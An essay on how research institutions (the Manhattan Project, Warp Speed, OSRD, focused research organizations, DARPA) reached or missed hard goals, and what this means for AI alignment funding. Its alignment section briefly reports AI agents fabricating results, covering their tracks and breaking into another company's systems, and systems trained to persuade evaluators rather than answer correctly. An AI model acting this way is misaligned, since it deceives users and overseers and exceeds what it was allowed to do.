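# Which institutional designs have produced progress on hard, goal-directed research problems, and what they imply for AI alignment

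## What counts as a hard, goal-directed research problem, and how can we tell which institutions helped?

Goal-directed research is research organized to bring about a stated outcome, such as an atomic bomb, a vaccine against a particular disease, or a battery cheap enough to back up a power grid. Governments, companies and charities fund and run it in very different ways. For example, a funder might build a laboratory and give it a deadline, or spread grants among hundreds of professors without setting one. Some of these efforts reached their goal, while others spent heavily without reaching it. Science policy has long been concerned with how much of the difference comes from institutional design, meaning the rules for who picks the problem, who chooses the projects, how long funding lasts and who judges success. The question now has practical importance for AI alignment, the problem of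 making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, because funders in that field are choosing such rules.

### Research for understanding and research for use

For decades American officials sorted research along a single line, from basic to applied. Vannevar Bush, who led the country's scientific effort in the Second World War, gave the reasoning in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*. He argued that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that technology follows from it later. Donald Stokes rejected the line in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) because Louis Pasteur belonged at both ends of it. Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to stop rabies, anthrax and the spoiling of wine. Stokes's essay on the same theme, *Completing the Bush Model*, replaced the line with two questions, whether the research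 seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a use.

| | No use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

Klahr (2019) points out in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* that Stokes gave an example for the unnamed cell, the systematic recording of bird markings that went into a well-known field guide.

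Goal-directed research takes up the whole right-hand column of Stokes's table, which includes Edison's cell as well as Pasteur's. Stokes ranked no cell above another, but many writers treat Pasteur's cell as the place where all research ought to be. Klahr found that authors who reprint the table often add arrows pointing toward that cell.

A narrow aim can lead a researcher to miss a discovery. Edison once heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed what physicists now call the Edison effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to lighting. Stokes suggests that if Edison had stopped to ask what it meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. But research with a practical aim can also produce scientific discoveries. Irving Langmuir studied the surfaces of electronic components made at General Electric, and this work won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company patents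 that protected its market for years.

The table sorts research by motive and leaves out how much of the necessary science exists when a project starts, which may matter more for judging an institution. A short proposal, *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, would name the empty cell after the physicist Enrico Fermi, for work that turns existing science such as nuclear physics to a new use such as an atom bomb. This seems to misread Stokes, because a bomb is a use, so the work belongs on the right of the table. But the distinction behind the proposal is a good one, because a team that starts from known physics faces a different task from a team that must first discover it.

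At the other extreme, goal-directed research blends into routine development. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and development, uses uncertainty as one of its tests: when a project starts, nobody can say precisely what it will produce, what it will cost, or whether it will reach its objective. Building a prototype to find out whether a concept works, at a high risk that it won't, counts as research, but building a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate does not. The manual also recognizes "oriented basic research", which has a direction, such as saving energy, but no specific use in view. Such work falls just outside goal-directed research because it has no stated outcome by which to judge whether it is finished.

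A research problem is hard, in the sense used here, when competent people disagree about which approach will work, or whether any will. The amount of effort people have spent on a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is, as Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson argued in a 2008 article in *Nature*. According to Hill's summary in *Three rules for technological fixes*, researchers have studied both childhood vaccination and the teaching of reading at length, but the work on vaccination has produced far more useful innovation. Better-run institutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a vaccine does much the same thing wherever a nurse injects it, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school. An institution can therefore look good because its problem was tractable, and we can rarely check this by comparing two institutions that worked on the same problem.

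### Five choices that make up a design

Research funders differ in hundreds of details, but most disputes about them come down to five choices.

1. Who sets the problem? Researchers may propose whatever looks promising to them, or the funder may announce a goal and invite people to pursue it.
2. Who selects the projects? Many funders use peer review, which combines the judgments of several outside experts. Others leave the decision to one official with technical knowledge.
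3. How long does funding last? A researcher with three years of money cannot sensibly begin a ten-year project.
4. How do people judge progress? Some funders set milestones, which are intermediate results due by a fixed date. Others read the published papers, or wait for the finished product.
5. Who can stop the work? A conventional grant leaves the researcher in charge until the money runs out. Some funders keep the right to cut a project, or enlarge it, partway through.

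*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) sorts funders by who generates the ideas and who controls the work once it has begun. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical scientists, leaves both to the researcher. The Gates Foundation names a problem area and then lets researchers explore it. Venture capitalists wait for other people's ideas and then get closely involved in carrying them out. DARPA, the American defense research agency, and its energy counterpart ARPA-E strongly influence both the ideas and the work.

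The effect of each choice probably depends on the others. Azoulay and colleagues suspect, for example, that a funder who lets one official pick risky projects may do badly unless that official can also manage them closely and end the ones that fail. They describe such interactions as unexplored for research programs. If the choices do interact this way, a study that varies only one of them may miss a real benefit, and an agency that copies only one feature of a successful rival may gain nothing.

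### AI alignment as a research problem

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on examples and feedback. They do not write its behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do after training. The system is misaligned if it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and 29 governments backed, describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the goal used in training is a poor stand-in for the goal people had in mind. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but not at producing correct answers. At other times the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same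 place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

These failures matter more when AI systems act on their own. In May 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by fabricating results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without human direction, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators could reconstruct what had happened in these cases. Oversight is harder when systems are more capable than the people overseeing them, because those people cannot simply check the systems' work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes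 overseeing such systems as an open problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the same of alignment in general.

Under Stokes's two questions, alignment research falls mostly in Pasteur's quadrant, because people want a working result and do not yet understand trained systems well enough to guarantee one. It is less clear whether the field has a stated outcome. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities that drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, divides developing a trustworthy system into specifying the behavior people want, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) finds problems with each step. It argues that human intentions conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, and that no general procedure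 can certify that a complex system will meet a given target in every situation. Großmann particularly objects to the idea, which he attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that people could stop AI development, solve alignment once and for all, and then resume.

The mathematical results behind his second point concern the worst case, and Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. This leaves researchers with plenty of possible goals, but funders of alignment research must define success themselves, and others may dispute the definition after someone meets it. That is a significant problem for institutional design. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that DARPA's way of working suits any mission without quantifiable goals, and they give the example of an American program that set out to revolutionize the understanding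 of the human brain.

### Why success stories prove little

DARPA marked its fiftieth anniversary with a report on its achievements, including GPS and the internet. Such a list cannot show a success rate, because nobody has counted the projects that failed. Outsiders have had little chance to count them. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had ever gained access to the agency's internal archives. Any funder that backs enough projects will also have a few famous successes, whatever its rules.

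Selection also makes it hard to tell whether an institution helped, because able researchers go where the money and prestige are, and prestigious funders pick the best applicants. Suppose a foundation chooses the fifty most promising biologists in a country and does nothing but pay their salaries. Ten years later they will very likely have outperformed the average biologist, and the foundation will be tempted to credit its philosophy rather than its selection.

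Even with a complete list of projects and perfectly comparable researchers, there would be a statistical problem because a few projects yield most of the value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. The top tenth of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of the returns. They conclude that numerous economic failures should not count against a technology program, and that attention should go to its few big successes. They also warn that even a large portfolio of projects remains risky, because luck in the few biggest outcomes still affects the total.

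When breakthroughs are rare, twenty failed projects in a row are only weak evidence that a program is hopeless. Suppose each project has an independent 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that the first twenty all fail is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. A program three times as good would have a 54 percent chance of the same run of failures, and a hopeless program would fail every time. An evaluator who starts with even odds between the 1 percent program and the hopeless one should, after twenty failures, raise her probability that the program is hopeless from 50 percent to only 55 percent.

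A success would not help her much either, because one breakthrough in the first twenty projects would lead her to estimate a rate of 5 percent, five times the true rate. To rule out a 1 percent rate at the usual 95 percent standard, she would need to see about 300 failures in a row. Those failures would cost $900 million at $3 million a project, a figure that Azoulay and colleagues use to illustrate an ARPA-E program.

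An evaluator would also have to wait for results. Projects at ARPA-E often run for three years, but a new design for storing energy may take decades to change the market or the environment. Legislators set budgets long before then, so evaluators tend to count patents and papers, which arrive in time but may mislead.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of institutions differ in how well they separate the effect of the rules from other influences. Case histories do this least well, because a historian cannot observe the same project under different rules. A historian can still use documents and interviews to establish who made which decision in a project and what they knew at the time. One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that a design never works.

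A matched comparison sets people in one institution beside similar people elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found Howard Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants tied them to aims they had defined in advance. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as age, field and past publications, but not for anything a selection committee noticed about a candidate that no database records.

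In a natural experiment, an accident or administrative rule decides who gets what, for reasons that have little to do with merit. Suppose an agency ranks its applicants and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last winner and the first loser are nearly equal, so if winners and losers later differ consistently across many such pairs, the grant is the likely cause. This is better evidence of cause and effect than matching gives, but it only describes applicants near the cutoff. It also usually compares funding with no funding, while the question about design is whether one set of rules works better than another.

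A randomized trial can test directly whether an institution's rules help, because the funder assigns researchers or projects to different rules at random. Azoulay and colleagues list features that existing agencies could vary: the tenure of program managers (the technical experts who run their programs), the frequency of reviews, the length of projects and the level of funding. An agency could assign any of these at random. But breakthroughs are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. To have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the breakthrough rate from 1 to 2 percent, it would need roughly 2,300 projects under each set of rules. At $3 million per project, comparing two sets of rules would cost nearly $14 billion. A trial that funders could afford would have to count something more common, perhaps papers or working prototypes, and even a correct result about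 those may not show which rules produce more breakthroughs.

A government cannot assign a project as large as Apollo at random, or run it twice under different management, so the evidence on such projects consists of case histories. Comparing several of them, including failures, compensates slightly for the lack of a control group.

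## Why did some large dedicated projects reach their goal while others did not?

A large dedicated project gathers people, money and equipment under one management to reach a single goal. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Politicians have since asked for new Manhattan Projects on energy, cancer, Covid-19 and artificial intelligence, usually assuming that money and determined leadership will work again. The Human Genome Project and the American Covid-19 vaccine program delivered roughly what their leaders had promised, but the "war on cancer" that President Richard Nixon began in 1971 did not.

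### The Manhattan Project

By 1940 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and that the split releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other atoms in a chain reaction, but nobody had yet produced one. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the official account of the Manhattan Project. Smyth recalled that equally able physicists made conflicting predictions, and that they often had only submicroscopic amounts of material to work with. Physicists therefore had good reason to think a bomb was possible, but very little guidance from theory on how to build one.

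The Manhattan Project had to make an explosive material and design a bomb around it. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. It behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly different weight, and by 1941 physicists had listed seven ways to do this. The other was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg discovered that year and which forms inside a nuclear reactor. No reactor existed until Enrico Fermi's team got one working in Chicago in December 1942.

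In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They answered that they were probably right within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be between 10 and 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

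James Conant, who helped Vannevar Bush run the government's wartime research, had already seen a reason to pursue several methods under this kind of uncertainty. In May 1942 he told Bush that five production methods looked equally promising, and that unforeseen delays would probably make some of them six months or a year slower than others. If they dropped two or three, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders kept several methods going and, to save more time, skipped the usual pilot stage. Engineers designed and built full-scale plants while scientists were still studying the processes the plants would use.

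Even so, the project came close to failing. By the spring of 1944 both methods of separating uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were behind schedule, and neither had enriched the uranium enough for a bomb. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding a third method, thermal diffusion. The project's leaders had rejected it at the start as less promising, but the navy had continued to develop it on a small scale. Oppenheimer saw that it only needed to enrich uranium slightly, because the other plants could enrich its product further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental equipment. By April 1945 the three methods, once competing alternatives, were working as successive steps in one process.

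The plutonium route had a more serious problem. Los Alamos was working mainly on a gun design, which drew on long experience with artillery and used an explosive charge to fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and crush it inward. According to the Department of Energy's *Implosion Necessity*, Seth Neddermeyer ran the early implosion tests in relative obscurity until the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and suggested that much faster compression would solve several of the problems. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would fizzle before the two pieces met. On July 17 the leaders gave up the plutonium gun. They did not have enough uranium to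 use the gun design, and they had no working bomb design for the plutonium that was on its way.

Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around implosion within about two weeks. He set up one division to design the bomb and another to develop the explosives, and he moved people away from the uranium gun, which by then was ordinary engineering. He also wound down the plutonium gun so that work could restart within a month if the new measurements proved wrong. Implosion still looked unlikely to work. In August 1944 Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, and implosion bombs that spring only if the experiments went well. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on July 16. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed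 well over 100,000 people, so "success" here means only that the project met its technical goal.

The roughly $2 billion that the project spent clearly mattered, but money alone would not have saved the plutonium route in July 1944. Los Alamos had an implosion group to expand because its leaders had funded a backup that they did not expect to need. Lenfle also stresses that Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole effort, and that they had the authority to move staff from one approach to another. If a funder had instead given separate five-year grants to a gun laboratory and an implosion laboratory, most of the money and staff would have stayed with the gun laboratory after July 1944, and its director would have had good reason to ask for another year.

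Lenfle thinks the wartime setting does not limit his findings, because plentiful resources simply let managers use a wider range of strategies. This seems right about which strategies exist, but I would not extend it to how often they succeed.

A project with a tenth of the money might have had to choose one route in 1942, and the plutonium gun, the design Los Alamos then favored, could not have worked.

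### The arithmetic of parallel paths

The bomb project became the textbook case for parallel paths, which means funding several approaches to one goal at once because nobody knows which will work. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out the reasoning in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959). He concluded that parallel paths make most sense when the advance sought is large, the best approach is in real doubt, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He recommended that funders start several efforts in the cheap early stages and shorten the list as estimates improve. If there is no hurry, Nelson thought, more background research should come before any development.

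If four approaches each have a 30 percent chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or about 24 percent. Trying all four therefore gives a 76 percent chance that at least one works, compared with 30 percent for trying only one.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose instead that all four approaches depend on the same scientific claim, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If the claim is true, each approach has a 60 percent chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30 percent chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or 49 percent.

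| Number of approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all depend on one claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

When the approaches all depend on the same claim, no amount of money spent on them can raise the chance of success above 50 percent. Some of the money would be better spent on an approach that doesn't depend on the claim. If the funder already has three of the dependent approaches and can afford one more, a fourth of the same kind raises the chance of success from 47 to 49 percent, while an unrelated approach with only a 10 percent chance of working would raise it to 52 percent. This matters for alignment organizations that pursue several approaches, because those approaches may all assume, for example, that tests can reveal how a system will behave once people rely on it.

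Even when approaches are independent, each one adds less than the one before. In the table, the second adds 21 percentage points and the fourth adds 10. According to Lenfle, the RAND researchers found that the value of further approaches fell quickly after the third or fourth. But even a few percentage points can justify the cost of another approach if success would be valuable enough.

The Manhattan Project fits Nelson's argument imperfectly. Nelson recommended parallel paths mainly while they are cheap, but Groves built several full-scale plants, which he could justify only because he valued time more than money. The calculation also treats each approach as a separate attempt that works or fails by itself. In early 1944, none of the uranium methods was delivering what Los Alamos needed, and the project got its uranium by combining them. Lenfle's main criticism of the earlier literature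 is that it overlooked this possibility. He adds that the methods were unusually easy to combine because they all produced uranium at some level of enrichment, so one plant could feed the next without a redesign. In other fields, two partly successful approaches may not combine at all.

### The human genome and the Covid-19 vaccines

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. A consortium of laboratories in several countries did the work, with the US government as the largest funder. In April 2003, the consortium announced that it had finished, two years early and slightly under budget. Biologists already had a working method of reading DNA, and much of the task was making it faster and cheaper. Progress was also easy to measure, because anyone could count the letters and check the error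 rate.

The Human Genome Project had a rival from 1998, when the company Celera announced it would sequence the genome within about three years using a quicker method. The public consortium sped up, and the two sides announced drafts together in June 2000. It is hard to say how much each side contributed to the speed, partly because Celera could use the data the consortium published.

The Human Genome Project's choice of deliverable made success easier. The finished sequence of 2003 left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not handle, and researchers did not fill these in until 2022. More importantly, the consortium only had to deliver a sequence, although the project's supporters had talked a great deal about curing disease. If the stated goal had been to halve deaths from inherited disease by 2005, we would remember the same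 work as a failure.

Operation Warp Speed had a more practical goal. In May 2020 the US government announced that it wanted 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. The budget grew from about $10 billion to roughly $18 billion. The organizers explicitly modeled the project on the Manhattan Project (Gross and Sampat, *Crisis Innovation*, 2022). They supported six vaccines based on three different technologies and paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. Regulators authorized two of the vaccines in December 2020, but production lagged, and in January 2021 the supply was still far short of 300 million doses.

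Warp Speed's six vaccines used three technologies, but their chances of success were not independent, because all six trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six might have failed together, as in the right-hand column of the table. Earlier work on related viruses had provided good evidence for the target, so this was probably a reasonable bet.

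It is also hard to tell how much credit Warp Speed deserves. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech produced the first vaccine that American regulators authorized. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, but the government had promised to buy its doses. A comment in *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, cites this advance purchase together with DARPA's funding of the underlying mRNA technology about a decade earlier. Other countries also developed vaccines in 2020. It seems likely that a vaccine would have arrived without Warp Speed, but with fewer doses in the first months.

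### The war on cancer

In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the effort to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act in December. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research, roughly tripled over the next five years. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday.

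No general cure came. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the aging of the population, kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades, largely because fewer people smoked. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, observes that medicine had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, but not for breast or prostate cancer. Surgeons can often remove breast and prostate tumors when they find them early, so his contrast applies best to cancer that has already spread. The same agencies funded the work on all four cancers and the same kinds of doctors carried it out, so differences in management are unlikely to explain why only some became curable.

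The war on cancer is hard to compare with the Manhattan Project because it was also organized differently. Some campaigners had wanted an independent agency like NASA, but Congress kept the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health, and much of the new money went to university scientists for projects they chose themselves. A defender of large projects could therefore argue that nobody really tried the Manhattan Project's model on cancer.

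One part of the effort did come close to that model. From 1964 the cancer institute ran a large program of managed contracts to find the viruses that its leaders believed caused many human cancers, in the hope of developing a vaccine. The program produced no such vaccine, and the belief behind it turned out to be wrong for most cancers. Its support for the study of animal tumor viruses did help biologists discover in the 1970s that normal cells carry genes that can turn cancerous. That discovery was enormously important, but it was not the program's goal. Tighter management would probably have made little difference, because the managers did not know what causes cancer.

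### A known cause, a clear test and something to improve

Nelson had been thinking about such differences since his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Its title refers to a common complaint of the time, which asked why the United States could put people on the moon but could not fix the problems of its poor city neighborhoods. Nelson (2011) returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, citing education as an area of little progress and global warming as a problem for which new technology had been hard to achieve.

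He and Daniel Sarewitz turned his answer into three rules for deciding when research is likely to solve a social problem. Their article is also the source of the earlier contrast between vaccines and the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives the rules roughly as follows.

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution, as a vaccine does.
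2. People must be able to judge the effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson still see a place for research, but they advise funders to describe the research honestly, as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches that may succeed only in the long run and may well fail.

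The rules fit the genome project and the Covid-19 vaccines well. They also explain a good deal about the cancer effort, which in 1971 had no single cause to attack. The Manhattan Project fits less neatly. A chain reaction contains the whole link between cause and effect, and the test in the New Mexico desert showed clearly that the bomb worked. But there was no existing bomb to improve, and implosion was new even to the physicists who worked on it. The third rule, that a project should improve an existing technology, therefore cannot be a strict requirement. It may be better read as meaning that a project that has to invent its technical core needs more backups and more money.

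In a 2002 essay, Nelson asks why some fields have strong knowledge to draw on in the first place. He tentatively suggests that fields become strong when people can experiment cheaply and get quick, reliable results. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel and expect it to behave similarly in the air. Education researchers have had much less success, because methods that worked in a laboratory school often failed elsewhere, and nobody could say exactly what the original teachers had done. Nelson points out that theory can come later. Sailors learned that citrus fruit prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because almost anybody can correctly follow an instruction to eat limes.

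When a problem is poorly understood, Nelson considers it a poor bet to spend heavily on improving practice directly. He would begin with research that explains the problem, but he warns that such research can drift too far from practice to help. Brain science, for instance, has produced reliable findings that teachers can do very little with. Sometimes people may have to change the technology itself to make it easier to study.

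One reason for caution about this account is that it is much easier to apply afterward. We can see now that the physics of 1940 was good enough for a bomb, but the equally able physicists Smyth describes could not agree on this at the time. We can also check a judgment that Sarewitz and Nelson made in advance. According to Hill's summary, their 2008 article concluded that climate research should focus on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by around 90 percent, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of each year's emissions. Solar panels arguably met all three rules in 2008, since they were a standard product with an easily measured output and plenty of room for improvement. The rules may therefore be sound, but Sarewitz and Nelson seem to have misapplied them, and a funder using them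 will face the same difficulty.

The other reason is that a problem can appear to meet the rules and still be very hard to solve. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The cause was known, infection was easy to detect, and vaccines were an established technology. Forty years later there was still no effective vaccine. The virus mutates very quickly and lies dormant in immune cells, and almost nobody who catches it clears it. Most people recover from Covid-19, so vaccine developers in 2020 had evidence that the immune system could defeat the virus. Evidence that the desired result is possible may belong alongside the three rules.

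AI alignment does poorly on the first rule, because researchers understand little about trained systems, and perhaps on the second, because people disagree about what would count as success. By Nelson's deeper criterion, though, it looks much better than education or cancer, because researchers can copy an AI system exactly, change one thing, and run it thousands of times. Their difficulty is closer to the laboratory school's, since good behavior in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. This suggests that a large alignment project should find out when test results carry over before it tries to scale up a particular solution.

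### The wartime research office

The Manhattan Project grew out of a broader organization, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD is often a better model than the Manhattan Project for people who want to copy the war effort. OSRD began in June 1940 as a committee of eight, and by the end it had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. About 100 of these covered atomic research before the army took that work over in 1943. Other contracts led to better radar, mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments, and a fuze that used radio echoes to set off a shell near its target.

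The office operated under rules that were new in the United States. It paid universities and companies to do almost all of its research under contract. Its staff worked out priorities with the military rather than leaving scientists to propose whatever interested them. Specialist divisions ran their own programs with considerable independence. Where no suitable laboratory existed, the office paid for one, such as the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which employed over 4,000 people on radar at its peak.

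Bush and his colleagues also changed the rules when they saw a problem. The original committee was supposed to show that a device was practical and then hand it to the military for development. This arrangement left gaps between the laboratory and the factory, and it did not cover military medicine. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt enlarged the organization so it could also pay for development and medical research. It later sent staff into the field to help soldiers use the new equipment. Conant described the basic problem of wartime science as connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant, the factory and the battlefront.

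In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat describe the office as "many moonshots pursued all at once" under central management. They think this breadth would have helped in 2020, when Warp Speed concentrated on vaccines and no single agency was responsible for the dozens of other research problems the pandemic raised. This is plausible, although they acknowledge that the country's research system was far more developed in 2020 than in 1940. The response may have been scattered partly because the expertise was spread across the system.

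The office's list of achievements is impressive, but as evidence that its rules worked, it has the weakness of all such lists, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of the histories come from participants who had policies to promote. There is better evidence about what happened after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of all the inventions that the office funded and found that the spending set off clusters of high-technology industry around the country, with effects that lasted at least until the 1970s. Their preliminary evidence suggests that later government funding was not the cause. A large burst of applied research can therefore change a region's economy for decades, but we cannot tell from this study whether the same money would have done less under different rules.

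The setting was also unusually favorable. The office's customer, the military, knew what it needed and would use the results at once. Conant believed that research in a crisis has to rely on existing basic knowledge, and in 1940 decades of work in physics and chemistry was ready to be applied. Bush seems to have agreed, since his 1945 report asked for more money for basic research in peacetime and he did not propose to keep the office going.

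### Focused research organizations

Most problems will never attract the budget of a Manhattan Project. *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) proposed a much smaller kind of dedicated project. A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit, run like a startup, that builds one tool or dataset that universities and companies would not build. Universities reward individual achievement, so they struggle to keep a team of engineers working on one system for years. Companies can keep such a team together, but they have little reason to pay for something that everyone can use for free.

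Rodriques and Marblestone asked the US government to create 16 of these organizations over four years for about $1 billion. Each would receive $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. A chief executive would lead a full-time staff toward a concrete design goal or a measurable target. The staff would publish any interesting discoveries outside that goal and leave others to pursue them. The organization would close on a date fixed at the start, with renewal only in exceptional cases, so that it would not outlive its purpose. They also suggested that a program manager could choose the projects instead of a committee, because committees tend to avoid ideas on which experts disagree.

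The government did not adopt the plan as written, and philanthropists paid for most of the early examples. In 2021, Marblestone helped found Convergent Research, a nonprofit, to start such organizations. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the wiring of the brain. Cultivarium makes tools for growing and engineering microbes that biologists have rarely been able to study. The Lean FRO, which began in 2023, develops Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

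Evidence on whether focused research organizations work is still thin. Reinhardt (2022) wrote in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* that many of the new research organizations outside universities were too young to have clear results. An organization that started in 2021 and kept to the proposed five to seven years would finish between 2026 and 2028, so the first full terms are only now ending. The obvious measure of success is whether other scientists use what the organization built, but this can mislead when the work began before the organization did. Lean had existed for about ten years and had an enthusiastic community of mathematicians before its focused research organization began. An evaluator would have to estimate how much more slowly Lean would have improved with volunteers and ordinary grants.

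An organization with $50 million and one design goal can also rarely afford to develop a serious rival to its own approach in parallel, and its staff cannot switch approaches as easily as Oppenheimer's did. A funder could compensate by starting two or three organizations that pursue the same goal by different methods. Three organizations at the top of the proposed budget range would cost $225 million, and someone above them would need the authority to move money between them.

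## How does the program-manager model work?

At DARPA, a program manager joins for a few years, designs a research program, picks and steers its projects, and has the authority to move money between rival ones. As of 2018, the agency had roughly 100 program managers and spent about $3 billion a year on research at companies, universities and other outside organizations. The US government has copied this arrangement, called the ARPA model after DARPA's original name, for intelligence (IARPA), energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H).

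### One program from start to finish

A new manager usually comes from a university, a company or another part of government. Joshua Elliott, who managed DARPA programs from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program. He thinks that nine times out of ten the new manager ends up running a modified version of that program or a different one entirely. The first contract lasts two years and the typical stay is three to five, according to *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (Ranka, 2019), a first-hand account by a manager who served from 2008 to 2013.

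The manager first looks for a neglected area where there is a need and a fairly small investment could make a large difference. She asks military officers what they lack, visits laboratories and brings researchers together to argue about what is possible. She may also pay for a "seedling", a quick study that moves an idea "from disbelief to doubt", as Ranka puts it. He advises managers to know at least one possible solution, supported by rough calculations, but never to limit the program to it.

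The program manager then has to persuade the agency's leaders to approve the program. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model* estimates that designing a program takes 6 to 12 months, and at ARPA-E it can take 18. Programs often have a numerical target. When ARPA-E started a grid energy storage program in 2010, it considered only teams that could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry later adopted that figure as its benchmark.

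The process speeds up once the director approves. By Ranka's timings, the manager takes a month to write the public call for proposals, teams have 45 to 60 days to respond, evaluation takes two months and contracts take three. He gives the total as about six months, although these steps add up to nearly eight if they follow one another. Either would be quick for a government agency. The manager chooses the teams, and her office's leaders sign off. Many managers deliberately fund competing approaches. One persuaded his director to pay for six teams instead of four, because if all four had failed, the two he left out might have succeeded.

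The teams then report every quarter. Elliott also held meetings every six months, sometimes with 200 people, and working-group calls five times a week. A manager can give a promising team more money, change its milestones, or end its project. In one program, Elliott had spent four years and $10 million to $12 million on software that extracted claims about cause and effect from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with one adapted to the task, which worked at least as well on the first attempt. Under a conventional grant, the researchers themselves would have had to decide to discard their work.

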